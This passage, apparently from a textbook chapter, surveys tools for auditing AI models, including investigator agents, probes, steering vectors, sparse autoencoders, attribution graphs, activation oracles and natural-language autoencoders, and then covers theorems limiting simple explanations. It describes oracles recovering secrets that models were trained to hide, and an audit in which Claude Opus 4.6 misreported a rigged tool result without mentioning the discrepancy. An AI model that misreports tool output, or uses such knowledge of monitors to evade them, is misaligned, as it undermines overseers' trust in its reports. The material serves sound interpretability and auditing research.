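Suppose a model's answers to a request for legal advice have an average similarity of 0.90. If swapping the alleged crime lowers the similarity to 0.70, the crime scores 0.20. If swapping the client's name lowers it only to 0.89, the name scores 0.01. A name that scored 0.10 would be a reason to investigate, and Rauba and colleagues give an example of legal advice that depended on a name. A significance test shows whether the drop is larger than chance would produce. The method takes many queries. A prompt of 200 tokens, with five substitutes per token and 20 answers per version, needs just over 20,000. The score doesn't show whether the advice got better or worse.

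### Investigator agents

Word-by-word tests need a prompt to start from. An investigator agent, a language model that audits another model, can search for prompts that bring out a problem. Anthropic released an open-source example, Petri, in October 2025. A person writes a few sentences describing a situation to test. The agent then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Another language model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception.

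Other agents produce a written report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It questions the target model, forms and tests hypotheses, and submits its conclusions. The researchers can restrict it to conversation or give it tools that read the target's internals.

A transcript is good evidence that the target behaved in a certain way in that conversation, but it doesn't show the cause. It also doesn't reliably show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the agent was searching for problems. The scores depend on the second model's judgement, so auditors need to read some transcripts themselves.

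### Gradients

An auditor with white-box access can replace many of these queries with a single backward pass through the network, which gives the gradient of an output with respect to every number in the input. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives a simple attribution.

Gradients have the same trouble with redundancy as deletion. Take a model with the rule

negative score = min(1, terrible + awful)

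where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. When both are present, they add up to 2 and the score stays at 1. A slight change to either word has no effect, so both gradients are 0. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, here a review with neither word, and moving gradually to the real input x:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i on the straight line from x′ to x

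Each gradient is 1 along the first half of the line, where the two words' values add up to less than 1, and 0 along the second half. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, so each word gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the whole change in the score. The auditor still has to choose the baseline, and a different choice can change the attributions, as with SHAP. The calculation also uses inputs that match no real text, since a review cannot contain half a word.

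### Probes, the logit lens and steering vectors

The other white-box tools work on a model's activations. Most language models are transformers, which hold a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for each token and update it layer by layer. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which passes each token's list through a large set of neurons. Both add their results to the stream. The list after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

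A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To find out whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, an auditor could run it on 500 of each, save the activations h at one layer, and fit

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe then gives a probability for any new text, and it is cheap to run. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something that happened to go with truth in its training examples, such as sentence length. The lie-detecting networks trained by Goyal and colleagues, which did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, are a warning about relying on a probe outside the cases it was trained on.

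A language model multiplies its final activations by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers, so it needs no training. It gives the auditor a grid with the most likely next token at each layer. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the grid might show "sport" in the middle layers and "basketball" near the end. Each cell holds only one token, so the grid cannot show an inference like "the user is probably a child". Early layers may also store information in a form that the final matrix cannot decode, so a variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer.

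Steering vectors test whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour. The auditor subtracts the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set to get a vector v, and adds it while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv

where α is the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, compared a prompt telling Claude Opus 4.6 that it was undergoing testing with a matched control prompt. They could then push the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test" and compare the answers.

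If steering with a vector changes the model's answers, the vector has a causal effect, which a probe cannot establish. But adding almost any large vector will change something, so a fair test also needs random vectors of the same size. The steering strength can be hard to set. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) describe an auditing method that works best when steering brings the model close to incoherence, and that takes about 100 trial runs to tune.

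### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors require the auditor to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E, D, b and d are numbers that training adjusts to minimise

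‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activity, weighted by λ. Training fixes the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the features very small and the columns very large.

Suppose x is the pair (3, 4), and the columns of D include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly from the first two columns with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that such a feature corresponds to one concept, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

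A person or a language model labels each of the autoencoder's features after reading the passages where that feature is most active. The auditor then sees a list such as "legal documents: 4.1; requests for a refund: 2.7". Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model adds two numbers and at first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9".

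Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. An auditor who searched for one feature meaning "say *during*" would have missed some of them. Sometimes specific features take over part of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities may be inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

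### Transcoders and the replacement model

A list of features describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how one feature leads to another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a trace through the MLP can become too large to use, because a sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines a great many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input.

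A transcoder bypasses those neurons. It receives the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output through a few active features. This is the recipe for a global surrogate, applied to one component of the network. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

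a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k, l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) is the list of features, and ŷ(l) is the estimate of the MLP's output y(l). JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

Σ ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where Dᵢ holds all the output weights of feature i, and λ and c are settings. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features.

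A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

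The replacement for the small model chose the same most likely next token as the original for 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded many easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, small errors add up from layer to layer, and a surrogate that disagrees with the original on half the test prompts is a weak basis for conclusions about the whole model.

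For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy of the original model, called the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and keep its attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the stream fixed in the copy. Then, at each layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. The copy therefore reproduces the original's output exactly, but this is not evidence that it works in the same way, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

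### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's calculation. Its starting points are the tokens of the prompt and the error terms, its intermediate points are active features, and its end points are possible next tokens. The line from feature s to feature t has the strength

activation of s × weight from s to t

If a feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to the next feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. When the attention patterns and scaling are held fixed, these contributions add up exactly to the feature's input before the threshold is applied.

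Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, which lead to a "say DAG" feature. Full graphs can have millions of lines, so the software keeps only the influential parts. For another acronym, a graph of 236 points had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that features and prompt tokens, rather than error terms, supplied most of the important inputs. Cutting it to 55 points lowered the score to 0.70, so auditors have to balance length against accuracy, as they do with a decision tree.

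The replacement score, a stricter measure, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. In one example, it was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for transcoders trained separately for each layer. The rest came from error terms, whose origin the graph cannot explain. In a graph for a request to write malware that was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly everything on the scrambled words was an error term, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

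Because the graph describes a substitute model, the researchers test its predictions on the original. For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which fits the graph, and 8 is the last digit one would expect if the model had added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would give 92, so the match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence.

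In broader tests, a graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. One layer after a change, the local replacement and the original moved in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew over later layers, so graphs are better evidence about nearby steps than about a whole chain.

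The graph can also leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it chose (B), 1945. Its graph connected the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The model did this through its attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature.

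A transcoder can match a model's behaviour using different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy Boolean logic model whose true steps are known. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own graphs. In one case, transcoders trained layer by layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer version collapsed the chain and didn't show this interaction.

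Auditors may not always need a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed individual neurons on their measures. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits using the neurons directly. Doing so would remove the error a transcoder introduces, although someone would still have to work out what each neuron does.

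### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

Another approach is to train a network whose own parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

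To find the part of a model that performs a task, researchers fixed as many components as they could at their average activation while keeping the model's error below a target. On 20 simple tasks, the remaining circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections:

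1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Few explanations pass this kind of test, where understanding the mechanism reveals an error nobody had looked for.

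Each of the three circuits studied closely took a researcher about a day, and these were among the simplest. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, so no company is likely to deploy one as its main product.

Bridges are meant to make the method useful for existing models. The researchers train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges connecting the two before every attention step and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back. During training, the researchers penalise errors in both conversions. They also run hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and penalise any difference between a hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. The sparse model is therefore a surrogate trained to match the dense one at many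 points inside the network as well as at the output.

Gao and colleagues tested bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to look like the signal for a single one. When they passed this change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two successes on a tiny model show that bridges can carry a meaningful change from one model to the other, but they don't establish whether the two models generally compute things in the same way.

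Later work has questioned how well the circuits describe even the sparse models. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computation. Gao and colleagues had warned that fixing components at their averages is an imperfect test. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that the size and overlap of circuits can also depend on how researchers extract and compare them.

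Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when a single weight matters, without first choosing a task. They set the weight to zero, find the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least three quarters of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most a quarter.

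About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model passed reliably on text not used to write the rules, as did 9.6 per cent in another sparse model. In two dense models, 1.5 and 0.4 per cent passed reliably. Sparsity helps considerably, but a short rule still fails to account for most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models.

### Activation oracles

Feature lists and graphs take skill to interpret, but an activation oracle lets the auditor ask questions in ordinary language. It is a copy of the target model, trained further to answer questions about the target's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt developed the idea in *LatentQA* (2024), and Karvonen and colleagues extended it to a wider range of questions.

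The auditor runs the target on some text, saves activation vectors from one layer, and gives the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each vector and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own processing, the software adds each saved vector v to the activation h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the size of h, so vectors from different layers have a similar influence.

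Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Instructions.** The target has instructions to behave in a certain way, for example to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about its behaviour.
- **Classification.** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- **Context.** The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it receives.

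Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The oracles have found some secrets that researchers had trained models to hide, in several cases more often than older white-box tools did.

In training, the correct answers come from text that the researchers can see. An oracle may therefore reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, a problem called text inversion. An auditor who already has the text then learns nothing new. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a name. The oracle had to find, say, the person's favourite food in activations from a text that didn't mention it. It was right about 14 per cent of the time with open-weight models, against about 5 per cent for an untrained copy, and 35 per cent of the time with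 Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The oracles therefore found information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. This may be partly because the targets' own knowledge of the fictional people was unreliable. An auditor would have trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones, because the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers when it has little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also finds faults in the training data, and proposes using better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text generated by the target.

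The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler method and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10 per cent. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, do not need a question. They have the same general design as a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the feature list. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a description z. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Both start as copies of the target model, and training minimises the average of

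‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

The verbaliser produces nonsense without initial preparation, so the researchers begin with text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. In the main stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor recovers the activations most accurately. The share of variance explained, which is R squared calculated for activations instead of scores, is typically 30 to 40 per cent after the first stage and 60 to 80 per cent after the second.

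The training objective does not require descriptions to be true. A false statement earns the same reward as a true one if the reconstructor produces the same numbers from it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description wrongly named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not mention but which fits its subject. Deleting false but related claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

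The verbaliser's fluency is not evidence that what it writes is accurate, because it is a language model and could write fluently from the start. It may also add inferences that go beyond what the activations contain. Its style, and perhaps some of its content, comes from the Claude summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that these introduce unknown biases.

Claims in the descriptions about general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. These patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is harder to establish whether they hold for claims about the model's reasoning. An outside test, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, points out that if a description mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, it is probably wrong about the computation, but nobody can rule out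 that it is right.

A better check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. When they applied the vector strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", though the method succeeded only about half the time and some endings were odd. This is decent evidence that the activations contained a planned rhyme, but not that everything else in the description was accurate. The description also referred to lines of verse that didn't exist.

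Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of longer conversations have to choose which tokens to describe.

### One prompt through three tools

An example from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how differently these tools present the same event. The user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that users could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

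| Tool | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | A transcript in which the tool returns 492 and the model reports 491 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Descriptions suggesting that the model had already worked out 491, with references to deception and incorrectness at the token where it gives its answer |
| Attribution graph | A diagram in which a feature for "ends in 91", active since the original question, outweighs a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output |

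The transcript shows that the model misreported the tool's result, but not why. The model might have overlooked the output, judged it to be incorrect, or kept an answer it already had. The descriptions suggested the last explanation to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Their graph, built from sparse autoencoder features, supported it by tracing the 491 to a calculation made before the tool ran.

An auditor who read only the descriptions might also have reported that the model planned to deceive the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded instead that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to hide it, because the references to deception appeared only at the answer and not in the tokens before it. That reading is plausible, but it rests on the timing of a few phrases from a tool that often gets details wrong, and no feature in the graph would confirm it or rule it out.

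## What can be proved about simple explanations

All these tools give an account that is simpler than the model. Experiments can show how good such an account is for the models tested, but proofs can cover every model of a given kind. Several proofs establish limits on what a simple explanation can do. The best-known objection to surrogates is also largely a logical argument.

### Rudin's argument

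Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on surrogates to explain opaque models that affect someone's liberty, health or credit. The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that matched the target model on every input would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original.
2. A simpler explanation therefore differs from the target on some inputs. In Rudin's words, "Explanations must be wrong."
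3. People cannot tell whether the explanation they receive is one of the wrong ones, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, someone can build a readable model that predicts about as well.
5. People who make such decisions should therefore use a readable model from the start.

### Complex models that compute something simple

A long model can compute a simple function. Suppose a boosted model has 200 trees, each of which adds 0.005 to an applicant's score if income is at least 40. A reviewer would have to read 200 trees, but a surrogate with a single rule, which adds 1 if income is at least 40, reproduces every score exactly.

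Rudin allows for this case and says the original model would then have been interpretable all along. This definition is reasonable, but an auditor may have to fit the surrogate to discover that the model was simple.

The auditor also has to establish that the surrogate matches the model for every possible applicant. With 10 yes-or-no inputs, 1,024 queries cover every case. With 30 inputs it would take over a billion, so the auditor would need to read the trees and prove the match. A surrogate that matches on every possible input, including applicants who don't exist, shows which inputs affect the decision. The surrogate in the earlier example, which used address in place of income, matched only on the applicants in the sample.

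### Complex models with no small tree

At the other extreme is the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are yes and 0 otherwise. Suppose a target model computes the parity of 10 yes-or-no inputs, with all combinations equally likely, and an auditor fits a decision tree that tests at most nine inputs on any path. At every end point of the tree, at least one input is still untested. That input is yes in half of the cases that reach the end point, and changing it flips the parity. Exactly half of those cases therefore have odd parity, so whichever answer the tree gives is correct for only half of them.

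The tree's fidelity is exactly 50 per cent, no better than guessing, even though it can have 512 end points. A tree that asks about all ten inputs has 1,024 end points and always matches the model. An auditor who added one level of questions at a time would see no improvement until the last level, and would probably stop before reaching it.

A lemma in *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) extends the point beyond trees. It implies that a parity of ten inputs has zero correlation with any sum of terms that each involve nine inputs or fewer. An additive surrogate, which sums a separate contribution from each input, is the simplest such sum, so it would also fail completely.

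Both results assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. If nine of the ten inputs never varied among real applicants, one question would be enough. The failure also depends on which questions the surrogate may contain. The question "Is the number of yeses odd?" is easy to understand, and a tree that could include it would need no other questions.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how the choice of questions affects the size of the tree. They take a target that answers yes or no, and a set of simple questions (technically, one of bounded VC dimension, which limits how flexible the questions are). They proved that there are only three possibilities:

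- **No good approximation.** For some distributions of the data, every tree has an error that extra questions cannot remove. An example is a target that says yes inside a circle, when the questions can only ask how high up a point is.
- **Good approximations of unpredictable size.** Some tree is as accurate as the auditor likes, but no limit on its depth holds for all distributions. This happens if the questions can use any straight line, because the tree should need more lines as the data crowd around the edge of the circle.
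- **One fixed depth.** A single limit on depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution. This happens if no data fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, because a polygon with a fixed number of sides then separates the two groups.

The theorem rules out anything in between, such as a depth that grows slowly and predictably as the auditor demands more accuracy. But a fixed depth can still be large. The tree for ten-input parity has a fixed depth of ten and is unreadable. The theorem also doesn't help an auditor find the tree. Rudin is right that most simpler models will be wrong somewhere, but their error can range from zero to that of random guessing, so the auditor has to measure it.

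### Whether people can spot a wrong explanation

Rudin gives the example of a simpler model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then wrong, so Rudin concludes that nobody can trust any of them.

This claim is too strong when applied to outputs. A lender explaining a decision knows what the decision was, so if the surrogate predicts approval for someone the model refused, the lender can see the disagreement and withhold the explanation. The surrogate can also give no output in regions where it does badly, though it then covers fewer cases.

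Cases where the surrogate and the model agree for different reasons are much harder to notice. Rudin describes a surrogate that predicts rearrest from a person's race, although the model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, which would at least discourage auditors from reading causes into them.

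### Whether a readable model is available

Rudin's case for readable models is that, because data are finite, many different models may predict almost equally well. If this group, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. Rudin acknowledges that this is a conjecture about typical data.

Rudin's own experience supports it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, and readable models helped the team find errors in the data. In a 2018 contest to explain predictions of credit default, readable models did as well as opaque ones.

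The evidence from other tasks is less favourable. In Craven and Shavlik's heart disease task, the tree trained on real outcomes did much worse than the neural network, while the TREPAN tree, which learned from the network, came close to it. A readable model could therefore be nearly as good as the network, but the network was needed to produce it.

Rudin's claims are strongest for tables of records with meaningful features. For photographs, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they came from. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but not why it scored them as similar. For language, readable models remain far behind ordinary ones. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained need far too much computation to compete.

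Rudin proposes a rule forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes uses when an equally good readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems the better place to start, because it would produce the evidence needed to apply the stronger one.

Rudin's conclusion is good advice for a deployer who is still choosing a model for tabular data. It is less useful to an auditor who has to report on an opaque model that a company already uses. A readable replacement might make better decisions, but it would not show why the old model refused somebody last year.

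### Understanding from false models

Another reply to Rudin is that a false model can still help people understand. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model in which molecules are infinitely small and never collide. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez asks whether short rule lists and small trees can similarly help people understand an opaque model.

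Páez thinks they can, but finds that the comparison with science fails in several ways. A toy model in physics and a full theory both describe the same part of the world, while a surrogate describes another model, which may have learned only useful correlations. Physicists can also hope to restore the missing detail as their methods improve, but restoring all the detail to a surrogate would produce the model it was meant to explain. Some scientific idealisations keep only the causes that make a difference, and there is a right answer about which causes those are. But several surrogates can match a model equally well while using different features, and Páez says there is no known ground truth for choosing between them.

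That last claim is too strong if the auditor can query the model. If one surrogate relies on address and another on income, the auditor can change an applicant's address, keep the income the same, and see whether the decision changes.

Páez concludes that a surrogate is valuable for what it lets people do with the target, such as draw correct inferences about it or find out how to change a decision. One example is a small tree that imitates a random forest for diabetes risk. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list. This is evidence that the tree was more useful than the rule list, but the comparison did not include people who had neither.

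Two of Páez's other examples, a list of rules for stroke risk and a two-feature checklist for releasing defendants before trial, were learned from real records rather than from an opaque model's outputs, so they support Rudin's case for readable models better than they support surrogates.

How accurate a surrogate must be depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A rough surrogate may be enough to show an applicant that debt matters more than savings. An auditor who reports that a bank ignores address needs a surrogate that correctly shows whether address affects the bank's decisions.

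### What an attribution allows a reader to infer

A list of attributions is an even simpler explanation, and people often use one to predict what would happen if a feature changed. This can fail even for a model with one input. If that input is income, SHAP attributes the whole difference between an applicant's score and the background average to income. An applicant who scores 0.6 against an average of 0.4 therefore has an attribution of +0.2 for income, whether earning a little more would raise or lower the score.

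Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to f(x) − average of f over the background data, where f is the model and x is the case.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

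Suppose a reader uses the attributions to decide whether a model's output stays flat or rises as one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. Specificity is the probability that the reader says "flat" when the output is flat, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader says "rises" when it rises. Both refer to the model on which the reader does worst. For any way of reading the attributions,

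specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin does equally well, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as rising and falling.

The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model has both. The model behaves as required near the case, and its outputs farther away can be whatever makes the comparison with the background data give that value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even though one rises near the case and the other falls, so a reader cannot use the attribution to tell them apart.

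The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and some background data must lie outside the range the reader is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption.

A worst-case limit might matter little if worst-case models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 neural networks on each of eight datasets and compared attributions with what happened when they changed a feature. They tested whether the attributions could show if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME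 did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

Some situations escape the theorem. Attributions are reliable if the model is linear, and a gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. An auditor can also query the model directly. If the output cannot change faster than L times the input, and the smallest change that matters is ε, then n random queries about one feature never raise a false alarm and have

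sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the effect, and five queries together have a 92 per cent chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For 10 features, such as 10 pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. A program could still send that many to most models quickly, and the results would address the question the auditor actually asked.

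### What the reader has to know already

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, consider a reader who knows what kind of function the model is and what it decided in one case. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on other cases that the reader could not already rule out. Common explanations of tabular models can fail to meet even this weak requirement.

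| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A differentiable function | Limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same decision) | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
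| Counterfactual (an altered case with a different decision) | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |

The reason is much the same in each row. A sufficiently complex model can fit the explanation by adjusting its behaviour on cases the reader never checks, and still do anything on the cases the reader cares about. This holds however many explanations of the same kind the reader collects, and even if the provider is honest.

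An anchor with no exceptions and the nearest possible counterfactual both work for trees of any depth, because each fixes the decision throughout a region. With the nearest counterfactual, every case closer to the original must get the original decision. Ordinary software searches for a close counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

These results concern certainty, and leave open whether many explanations could together show that some behaviour is very unlikely, which is often all an auditor needs. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest publishing a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation, but this helps less for large models. Krishnamoorthy's hypothetical boosted model, for example, is equivalent to a single tree at most 800 questions deep. With that limit, the proof that SHAP is informative uses a sample of more than 2⁸⁰⁰ cases.

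Correlated features cause a separate problem. Suppose a lender trains the same kind of model twice, and the two versions are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on income and the other on home value. If the same ranking of features is used for both versions, it must be wrong about one of them unless it leaves income and home value unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained versions and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Reporting a tie is probably the most honest choice for a lender who retrains the model often.

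### Checking explanations that someone else supplies

So far we have assumed that the explanation is genuine. Applicants who receive an explanation from a bank usually cannot query the model to check. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked what applicants could establish by pooling the explanations they received.

In this set-up, the auditors have n real cases, with a decision and a local explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside it. The auditors want to estimate the share of bad explanations, meaning those whose rule gets the model's decision wrong for at least a fraction γ of the people in the region.

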